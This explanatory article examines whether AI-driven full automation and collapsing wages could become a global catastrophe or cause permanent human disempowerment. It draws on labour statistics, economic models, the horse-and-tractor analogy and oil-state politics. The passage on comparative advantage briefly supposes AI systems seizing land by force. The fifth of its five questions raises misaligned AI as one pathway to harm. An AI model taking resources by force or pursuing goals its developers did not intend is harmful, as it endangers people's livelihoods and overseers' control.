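# Loss of human economic participation as a global catastrophic risk

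## What the claim is and what counts as a catastrophe

The loss of human economic participation is a possible result of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which machines would take over nearly all paid work. Most people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence as buyers, taxpayers and citizens. Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about how machines affect employment, mostly asking which workers lose out and how soon they find other jobs. A newer claim is that full automation, in which machines could do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people, could cause harm in every country, and that people might have no way to reverse it.

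People disagree about whether the loss of human economic participation is among the gravest dangers of AI. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had described superhuman intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," Blumenthal added. Altman had meant that AI might kill everyone, and people mocked the senator's guess online. In the blog post *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone grants that the mockery was reasonable but asks whether the two threats are so different. She suggests that if AI replaces almost all human work, people could end up with very little control over the resources they need to stay alive.

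### How wages tie people to the economy

People take part in an economy as workers, buyers, owners, taxpayers and decision-makers, and for most adults, wages support the other roles. A bus driver spends her wages on groceries, which leads shops to stock what she and people like her want. She also pays tax and contributes to a pension fund that owns shares. She and her colleagues can bargain over how the company runs because they can stop the buses by striking. If she loses her job permanently, she still has some pension and can vote, but she quickly loses her spending and bargaining power.

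*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a six-step argument that covers the economy, culture and the state. It starts from two American figures. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, is around 60 per cent. On this picture, the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. It serves them tolerably well because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want.

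The paper describes both shares as stable, and current data support that only in part. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025), put consumer spending at 67.9 per cent of GDP in 2024, and the share has stayed between 66 and 69 per cent since 2000. But it was close to 60 per cent from the early 1950s to about 1980. It reached 81.8 per cent in 1932, during the Great Depression, so a high share does not prove that consumers are doing well. It fell to 48.4 per cent in 1944, when the economy was geared to war production, and was back up to 63.4 per cent two years later. An economy can evidently shift away from consumer spending and then return to it. However, the wartime government needed its people in factories and in uniform throughout, and full automation would remove that need.

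The labour share looks less steady than the paper suggests. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), reported a share of 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Comparing this with 60 per cent would exaggerate the fall, because the Bureau's figure excludes farms, government, non-profit bodies and households and covers only about three quarters of GDP. But the Bureau's own *Nonfarm Business Sector* series (2026) also shows a fall of 1.6 per cent in a year, or a little under one percentage point. None of these figures shows that AI caused the decline.

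Wages also give people influence over government. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to that reliance. A state that could raise its revenue from machines and defend itself with them would need its citizens' consent less. The claim therefore concerns power as well as income. Whittlestone makes the same point about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which would give people without jobs money to live on but would not by itself give them a say.

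### Catastrophe and permanence

*Global catastrophic risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could inflict serious damage on human well-being on a global scale. According to Seth Baum's review (2009), the book puts the size of such a catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

A loss equal to one year of American consumer spending would meet the money test without a single death, even after the test is adjusted for inflation since 2008. That spending was running at $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of scenarios in which people lose control of AI. For a scenario that ends in decades of economic dislocation, it assumes damage on the scale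 of the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15 per cent in three years. It calls this assumption conservative because the Depression figure covers only those three years. World output now exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a 15 per cent fall would cost more than $15 trillion annually. For human extinction, the *Playbook* uses $543.5 trillion, the average of the jurist Richard Posner's estimate of $600 trillion and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. A depression caused by job losses could therefore count as a global catastrophe even if its annual cost were about a thirtieth of the *Playbook*'s figure for extinction.

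Existential risk is a separate category, defined more by permanence than by the number of dead. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies the term to threats of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to the potential for desirable future development. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise defines it by the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed a billion people would not be existential in this sense if the survivors rebuilt.

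The definition also covers some outcomes that people survive, which is why job loss is relevant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment can happen even while people prosper. It requires that humanity lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines does not meet that standard by itself, since people may keep the right to overrule the machines, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

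Whether a world of comfortable people without influence counts as a catastrophe depends largely on what "desirable" means in Bostrom's definition. Someone who thinks only welfare matters could see little loss if the population is well fed, healthy and entertained, while someone who thinks people's control over their own future has value in itself will see a very large one. There is also a practical worry on either view, because people without influence stay comfortable only as long as whoever or whatever runs the economy keeps providing for them, and they have no remedy if the provision stops.

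### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and they distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through ownership of capital or payments from the state, while their part in the economy shrinks. Suppose that people start with all of the income, and that their total income then doubles while the whole economy grows fiftyfold. They end up twice as rich but with only 4 per cent of the income, and they hardly matter as customers. A much smaller gap of this kind already appears in American statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, so workers earned more but their share fell. That is not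 disempowerment, but it shows that a rising standard of living is poor evidence that people's share is holding steady.

In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, even though the economy around them may be enormously rich. AI systems, or the companies that run them, might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Producers might also stop making goods that only people want, once people account for too small a share of demand to be worth supplying. A common marker for this danger is the subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Matthew Barnett, a researcher on the economics of AI, who puts the probability that wages fall below that level at roughly 33 per cent within 20 years and 67 per cent within a century. The paper presents these odds alongside possible economic growth of 25 per cent a year or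 more, so the fall in wages would come during a boom.

A wage below subsistence does not by itself amount to absolute disempowerment, because people may also live on savings, land, shares, help from relatives or state payments. Most children and pensioners, for example, earn no wage but have enough to eat. Relative disempowerment can become absolute, however, if those other incomes depend on the goodwill of a government or owners who no longer need anything from the recipients.

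### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about AI and work often conflate the claims that mass unemployment would be harmful, that it would be a global catastrophe, and that it would be permanent. Almost everyone accepts that it would be harmful. To show that it would be a global catastrophe, one has to explain why pensions, benefits, charity and new kinds of work would fail in many countries at about the same time. To show that it would be permanent, one has to explain why people who could see what had happened, and who could still vote and were still in the majority, could not undo it.

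Expert surveys can group quite different positions under one risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 specialists, includes the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" among the risks it assesses. One comment under that heading gives lapses of driver attention in partly self-driving cars as an example of substantial harm. Another refers to plausible catastrophic outcomes within five years, and a third treats the devaluation of labour as built into the economic and political system whatever regulators do.

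*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is more explicit about the steps. Its flowchart runs from capable AI to widespread use, then to people losing viable jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. The argument depends most on the last step, which holds only if nothing replaces the lost wages. The paper in effect concedes this when it argues that the process is difficult to stop at its source, because capable AI is largely desirable, and that much of the protection has to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

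Treating these claims as one has confused an argument among people who work on AI risk over whether technological unemployment, meaning the loss of jobs to machines, is the main danger from AI. Those who thought it was argued that societies look after people largely because people produce things of value. Once machines produce those things, that reason disappears and societies no longer need to keep people alive. Critics replied that having no job is not in itself dangerous, since retired people can live contentedly without one. They also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything.

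Comparative advantage means that trade between people and machines can be worthwhile even if machines are better at every task, but it doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. In the time it takes to cook a meal, the machine could write five reports and the person only one, so it is still worth having the person cook while the machine writes. But if anyone can rent as many such machines as they like for 20 cents an hour, a machine-cooked meal costs one cent in machine time. Nobody will then pay a person more than a cent to cook one, so the person earns at most a cent an hour.

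The critics have a better reply, which is that a person with land can grow food on it, or put one of those cheap machines to work there, and needs no employer. On this view, AI systems could kill everyone by taking the land by force instead of buying it, but that resembles war far more than unemployment. Others objected that most of the world's people own very little, so driving the value of labour to zero would surely be a catastrophe for them. The critics answered that they had denied only that it was an existential risk. Both claims can be true, because worthless labour could ruin billions of people who have nothing else to sell and still leave enough owners in control of enough resources for humanity to recover.

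That result depends on property rights lasting, which neither side could take for granted. Property rights hold because courts and police enforce them. If AI systems take over enforcement, a landowner's property is only as secure as those systems are reliable, so the economic question depends partly on the technical question of whether AI does what people intend.

### Five questions for any such argument

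An argument that leads from lost work to catastrophe has to answer five questions.

1. By what mechanism does the harm spread? Wages too low to live on, governments that no longer need taxpayers and markets that stop serving people are separate chains of cause and effect, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.
2. Where is the threshold, the level of some quantity past which the harm becomes catastrophic or irreversible? A labour share of 50 per cent still leaves wages as most people's living, and a share of 5 per cent does not.
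3. Who loses? It could be workers without property, or whole countries that own little of the new capital, or everybody, the owners included. If a small group of people ends up in control of the rest, that is power concentration, which differs from the disempowerment of all people and may call for different defences.
4. Can people reverse the loss, and until when? A vote, a strike or a tax can restore a lost position only while it still has force behind it.
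5. Does the harm require misaligned AI, that is, AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend? Kulveit and colleagues argue that it does not, and that people could lose their influence without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. If they are right, a company could build AI that follows its designers' intentions faithfully and still add to the danger.

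## The horse in the United States and two models of full automation

Between about 1920 and 1960, American farmers replaced almost all their working horses and mules with tractors. People who expect machines to replace human workers often cite this case because the animals lost nearly all their economic use while the economy that had relied on them kept growing.

### From 26.7 million animals to fewer than 3 million

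The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals remained, and farmers owned more than 4.5 million tractors. The number of horses in towns and mines fell sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. There was still plenty of work to do. Farms had more than four and a half times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1910, on roughly the same area of cropland, but tractors supplied 97 per cent of that power.

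A grown farm horse ate the yield of about three acres of cropland a year. At the peak in 1915, Americans used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers had switched the rest to growing food and fibre for people.

An owner keeps a working horse only if its work is worth more than its feed and care. Nobody will pay more for a day's ploughing by horse than the same ploughing costs by tractor, so every improvement in tractors lowered the value of the horse's work, but the horse still had to be fed. Once its work was worth less than its feed, even a free horse was not worth keeping. The economic historian Gregory Clark made this point about English horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), in a passage that Angry Bear's *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012) quotes. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work,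 but that it would not have paid for the feed.

Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders raised fewer foals. The inflation-adjusted price of a mature horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Olmstead and Rhode compare that price with the cost of rearing a colt, and find that a lasting 10 per cent drop in the ratio cut the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 per cent. By 1931 breeders were producing only half the colts needed to keep numbers steady. Slaughter mattered less at first. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that inspected slaughterhouses took 6 per cent of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956. Most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

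### Leontief's comparison with workers

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, as horses had lost theirs in farming. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he had used the horse to show how output per worker, the usual measure of labour productivity, can mislead. If the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, the harvest per horse rises every year, even as horses become a worse buy than tractors. Similarly, a telephone company that replaces its operators with automatic switchboards will record its highest output per operator when it has one operator left.

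The comparison between workers and horses failed as a forecast for the late twentieth century. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, Leontief was already making it in 1966, and it looked right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 per cent after rising from one business cycle to the next. But unemployment then stopped rising from cycle to cycle.

Tractors displaced people as well as horses, and what happened to those people helps explain why the forecast failed. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving American farms the work of about 1.7 million people a year, almost a quarter of the number still employed in farming. Displaced workers had far more alternatives than horses because they could learn another trade, and Csorba notes that jobs off the farm hastened the merging of small farms into larger ones.

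People also, unlike horses, own property and have political rights. Farmers owned their horses and decided how many to breed by comparing prices with costs, but nobody has that power over workers. Leontief argued that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. He wanted voters to choose shorter working hours and income support. The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, and then stopped falling.

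Full automation would remove only some of these differences. Learning a new trade would no longer help, because machines could do the new job as well and as cheaply. People would still have their property and votes, but these protect them by providing income from sources other than work.

The horse population later recovered. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines in January 1999, almost all kept for recreation. They may live more comfortably than their ancestors that pulled ploughs, but they depend on owners who can afford them and want to keep them.

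### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reply to the horse comparison is comparative advantage, which the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries. On this view, people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, because the machines' time would be worth more on other tasks.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because farm horses had a comparative advantage too. Csorba found that farmers in 1956 still used them for light jobs such as planting and cultivating, where a tractor's power mattered least. Horses pulled the planters on about 12 per cent of the land sown with corn and cotton planters. But about two thirds of the farms that used working animals used them for fewer than ten days that year.

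The rental price of a machine limits the wage of a person who does the same work. In a hypothetical example, a person can sort 60 parcels an hour, and a machine that rents for $5 an hour can sort 600. The machine does the person's hour of sorting for 50 cents, so no employer will pay the person more than that. At that wage, a person who works 2,500 hours a year earns $1,250. If the barest food and shelter cost $2,000 a year, the person earns $750 less than subsistence.

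If machines are instead scarce, and other businesses bid the rent up to $40 an hour, the person's hour of sorting is worth $4 and the yearly wage is $10,000. The machine is ten times as fast as the person in both cases, so the difference in wages comes entirely from the machine's rent. This is why Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, calls comparative advantage a misleading argument about wages.

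### Korinek and Suh: automation against capital

The price of machine work depends partly on how many machines there are and how many tasks they have to do. Korinek and Suh (2024) build a model around these two quantities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can.

They break all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do all the tasks, while machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks are complements, which means that doing more of one does not easily make up for doing too little of another, just as extra bricks do not make up for a missing roof.

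Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (robots, computers, factories) and L the amount of labour. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. At first, firms spread the capital over the automated tasks and the workers over the rest. Labour is scarce, so a worker earns more than a unit of capital does. The advantage disappears when

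Φ = K / (K + L).

With equal amounts of capital and labour, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens when they can do about 91 per cent. Beyond the threshold in either case, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, and some must take jobs that machines also do. A worker then earns the same as a unit of capital.

Even before the threshold, automation pushes wages both up and down. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also crowds workers into fewer of those tasks. If the capital stock stays fixed, the productivity gain has the larger effect at first and the crowding has the larger effect later, so wages rise and then fall. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that are strongly complementary. Wages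 rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Once machines can do around 83 per cent of tasks, wages start to fall, and they drop by about 85 per cent. Workers would get little warning, because their pay would still be rising quickly not long before it fell.

In reality capital does not stay fixed. Automation raises the return on capital, people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Suppose that some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but that the share left to people shrinks at a constant rate. With the values the authors use in their simulations, their formulas imply the following:

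- If the share shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, wages grow in the long run, and faster automation makes them grow faster.
- If it shrinks by between 9 and 18 per cent a year, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- If it shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, investment cannot keep up. Wages collapse and then stay flat, and the labour share goes to zero.

If instead there is a most complex human task, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. The authors simulate four scenarios:

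| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1 per cent a year and never run out | Rise by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Mostly disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

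In the collapse, pay falls in absolute terms. The model's formula gives a wage of about 1.4 units at the starting values, and the collapse cuts it by almost two thirds, to 0.5. In the baseline AGI scenario, the wage stays at 0.5 while output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. However, the model contains no price of food, so it cannot show whether 0.5 units is enough to live on. It also holds general productivity constant in these runs. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research as well, productivity rises and raises wages.

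The model also assumes a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the machines, so the household gets richer even as its wage collapses. Real workers would share in that gain only if they owned some of the machines or received part of the proceeds.

The collapse in the bout-of-automation scenario reverses itself because investment catches up while some work still needs people. After full automation, that kind of recovery is no longer possible. Korinek and Suh suggest that a society could reserve certain jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and that enough of these jobs would keep labour scarce. It could also slow automation, which would help workers but reduce output by a growing share.

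### Restrepo: a wage tied to the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research book, assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power (compute) can replicate what a person does, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Therapy can therefore be replicated too, though the therapist's human touch means that doing so takes a lot of compute. The chapter includes physical work by counting energy along with compute.

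Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and doing science. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which might include live performance, hospitality and crafts.

In this model machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Suppose only people produced energy. Because the number of people is limited while compute keeps growing, the economy would have ever more of everything else but the same amount of energy. Eventually it would be worth using machines to produce energy too. This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which does not require each side to specialise completely. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, it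 produces both goods and its costs set their relative prices.

Once machines do some of the same work as people, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute that the worker saves. Suppose replicating an hour of a surgeon's work takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit could produce 5 cents' worth of output elsewhere. The surgeon then earns $50 an hour. If the economy grows a hundredfold because it has a hundred times as much compute, the surgeon still earns $50 an hour.

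This is how the labour share can go to zero without any fall in pay. Let H be the compute needed to replicate all human work and Q the compute that exists. Labour's share of output can then be no larger than

H / (H + Q).

H stays fixed while Q grows, so the fraction shrinks towards zero. Supplementary work does not change this result. People may keep some of it permanently, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost. A musician may keep her job in such an economy, but her pay will not grow as fast as the economy does.

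In Restrepo's model, total wages end up higher than before AGI. Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they would produce as they used to and earn their old wages. If they can earn at least that much in the wider economy, workers as a whole have not lost, though individual workers still can. When compute is the scarce factor, each occupation's pay changes gradually. When firms are instead waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a job as soon as it arrives, and workers whose last remaining task is automated this way take a sudden pay cut.

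### Why one model has falling wages and the other does not

The two models seem to disagree about absolute pay because they measure it from different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy without compute, where people produce everything with their own skills. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is the same with no automation as with full automation, so their workers also lose nothing from that starting point. Workers today earn more than that wage because they work with machines, buildings and vehicles, most of which are useless without workers. Under full automation, the owners could run that equipment without them.

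Korinek and Suh's starting point therefore seems closer to the position of someone with a job now. Restrepo accepts that the argument about an AI-free zone fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. The chapter falls back on the claim that the total of wages and income from land and similar resources would still rise. That would help a farmer who owns fields but not a tenant.

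Pay can also fall in absolute terms well before full automation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers. People whose work AI can do, such as customer service staff and routine coders, move into other tasks and earn less than before, even as output grows. Nurses and managers, whom AI does not replace, see their pay rise in line with output, and the pay of engineers who build AI rises faster than output. In the model, therefore, only some workers lose at this early stage, and there is enough extra output to compensate them.

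### Barnett's estimate

Neither Restrepo nor Korinek and Suh estimate the probability that wages will fall too low to live on. Barnett does, in the article for the research group Epoch AI that dismisses the appeal to comparative advantage. He guesses roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives these odds as 33 and 67 per cent, which makes them look more exact than they are. They are one person's judgement, informed by an economic argument, and they combine the chance that AGI arrives within each period with the chance that wages then collapse.

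Barnett uses a standard formula for output, in which A is technology, L labour, K capital and W land or anything else that investment can't increase:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

The wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour. If AGI can replace any worker, adding AI systems is like adding workers, and each extra worker adds less output when everything else stays the same.

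Barnett expects different shortages to matter at different times. In the near term, AI systems may multiply faster than railways and factories. Suppose a = 0.6 (close to the traditional American labour share), b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 (the share Korinek and Suh give to fixed resources in an illustration). If the effective workforce grows a hundredfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls by 84 per cent. Technology would have to become about six times as productive to offset that.

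In the long run capital can grow to match the supply of labour, but land can't. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, the wage falls by 37 per cent with these values, and a productivity rise of about 60 per cent would cancel the loss. The land shortage is therefore the weaker of the two effects, and on these numbers the 20-year estimate must depend mostly on a shortage of physical capital. Barnett thinks this shortage may not last, since AI could help build factories and speed up research, and he considers it plausible that wages would rise for many years after AGI.

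The long-run pessimism rests on physical limits to innovation. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Innovation must therefore slow eventually, and further growth in the number of AI systems would then push wages down. This is a good reason to doubt that wages could rise forever, but a weaker reason to expect trouble by 2125, because AI would have to use up most of the possible progress within a century, and Barnett does not say when that would happen.

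The same percentage fall in wages would also affect people differently. If pay halved, someone earning twice the subsistence wage would drop to the threshold, while someone earning twenty times the subsistence wage would still earn ten times that wage. The poorest workers would cross the threshold first, and in many countries they have the least to fall back on.

Barnett says that the estimate concerns wages, not welfare, and he is broadly optimistic about how people would fare on other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *Life after work* and expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company with an interest in automation.

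### Competition for land and energy

The most serious difficulty for the subsistence argument is that cheap machine labour should also make food cheap, because robots could plough, harvest and deliver cheaply. A worker on a tiny wage could then still eat. Wages can fall below subsistence only if something that goes into the cost of food stays expensive. The obvious candidates are land and energy, which machines also need.

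Another invented example shows when wages fall below subsistence. Suppose that all usable land is taken, and that an acre can either feed two people for a year or hold solar panels that power 40 machines. Each machine does one person's work, and the hardware is free. A person's work for a year is then worth a year's rent on a fortieth of an acre, but feeding that person takes half an acre. If an acre could power only one machine, a year's work would earn the rent on a whole acre, twice what the worker needs. Once an acre can power more than two machines, a worker's wage no longer covers the rent on the land needed to feed them.

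Barnett expects machines to pass that point eventually. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AI system could get more done than a person with the same amount of energy. This would happen even if the machines did what their owners told them, as long as landowners rented to the highest bidder.

The horse is a poor guide here because tractors did not compete with it for feed. They ran on petroleum and freed 88 million acres of cropland between 1915 and 1960. Olmstead and Rhode argue that tractors also lowered crop prices by increasing harvests, which made feed cheaper and kept horses competitive for longer. Human workers would likewise stay competitive for longer if AI made farming more productive or energy more plentiful. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both land and energy. Solar panels can also go on deserts and roofs, where they take up no farmland.

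Restrepo's chapter puts the world's peak computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. These rough figures imply that eight billion brains had 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of the world's computers at that time. If computing capacity doubled every two years, machines would need 33 to 46 years to match them. Without more efficient chips, they would also need at least 80,000 times as much electricity. On this measure, energy would limit machines long before human work became negligible.

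The comparison with brains probably makes the gap look too large, though, because many jobs do not need a brain's worth of computing. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer does a sum in one operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. More efficient algorithms could greatly reduce the computing needed for other kinds of work.

If machines were already outbidding people for land and energy, an hour's pay would buy less and less food, housing and power. Rising electricity use by data centres would not be enough to confirm the argument, since a growing economy can use more power without pricing anyone out. The lowest paid would be affected first because they spend a larger share of their income on food and heating, and their losses might not show up in figures for average pay.

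## Oil states: governments that do not need their people's work

A rentier state gets most of its income from payments for a resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing its people's work. Foreign buyers pay the government directly, and few citizens help produce the resource. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who noticed that a government with oil money can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it more independent of them. It can also afford to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers summed this up by reversing an old slogan to read "no representation without taxation".

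People in oil states still have jobs, but their governments depend far less than other governments on revenue from that work. These countries are therefore the closest existing test of how rulers treat people whose work they do not need.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the early 1970s, and both came under autocrats who ruled for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Eibl and Hertog (2023) compare the two countries in *From Rents to Welfare*. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 and stayed above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so if both labels are right,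 the gap in 2010 was even wider than these figures show. President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage controls Equatorial Guinea's oil money, and the country has few working public services apart from the security forces.

Some theorists expected oil rulers to neglect their people, because a ruler with oil gains little from a productive workforce and may fear an educated one. Others expected rulers to buy political peace with generous welfare. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers normally neglect their people, but turn to welfare when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Oil revenue lets these rulers pay for both soldiers and schools without raising taxes.

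Oman shows the change within one country. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the mid-1960s, refused to share the income. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. By then, a regional rebellion that began in 1965 had become a Marxist movement aiming to take the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked the armed forces in the Omani heartland, and that July the Sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

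Qaboos told the British that the country's stability depended on rapid development. Government spending more than doubled by 1971. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 in six months, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Military spending grew too, and still made up 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. The government had defeated the rebels by 1976, but it kept providing generous services.

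To test whether the pattern holds elsewhere, Eibl and Hertog studied countries with at least $500 of oil income per person. When a movement threatened the central government, they compared the country with a statistical estimate of how it would have developed without that threat. Over the following 15 years, access to health care and education became more equal, and secondary school enrolment rose to 15 percentage points higher than estimated. Results for primary schools were mixed. They found no consistent gain in countries without oil, or where the rebels wanted only to break away. The effect also seems to depend on the movement being left-wing, since such movements demand redistribution. Rulers increased repression as well as welfare.

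The study does not establish that oil itself makes rulers neglectful, because Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less than rulers without oil. They say their method cannot test this.

Norway became generous without any threat of revolution. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about AI and rentier states, quotes the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on the reasons. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and when it found oil it already had a competent civil service, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl adds that Norway was already wealthy, so its government felt no urgent need for new revenue.

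One country's experience cannot prove that institutions made the difference, but there is better evidence from Brazil. A fixed formula that local politicians cannot influence divides offshore oil royalties among its municipalities. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities and found that oil money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where the institutions meant to check them were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on administration and campaigns.

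### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think AI could give every government an oil ruler's incentives. In their account, states and large companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. A state pays for schools, courts and roads partly because productive citizens yield more tax. A technology company gives its engineers free meals and does their laundry because it cannot easily replace them.

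If AI does the work more cheaply than people, companies earn their profits from AI systems and the state collects its revenue from those companies. The state then gets no return from educating people. Drago and Laine use the example of teachers to answer the common objection that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to fund schools. A state could tax AI companies to give everyone an income, but it might then fall behind states that let the companies keep the money.

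People's remaining leverage is their ability to threaten those in power, but the authors expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless. They do not regard any of this as certain. They write that culture and institutions are very slow to change, but they expect incentives to prevail in the long run.

The argument is weakest on elections. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, and an important reason is that pensioners vote. A government has reason to spend on people who can remove it, even if it expects no economic return. A loss of tax revenue would therefore not be enough for the intelligence curse to take hold in a democracy. Elections would also have to stop deciding who governs, or elected governments would have to lose control over the companies they tax. Drago and Laine partly allow for this, because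 they expect autocracies to succumb and call democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse.

### The state budget as a warning sign

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. They report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in 2022 in the average member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. They put resource income at about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse is taking hold when budgets elsewhere look more like those of these three countries than like the OECD average.

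The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) gives final figures for 2023. The table shows three taxes as percentages of all tax revenue.

| | Corporate income tax | Personal income tax | Social security contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 11.9 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
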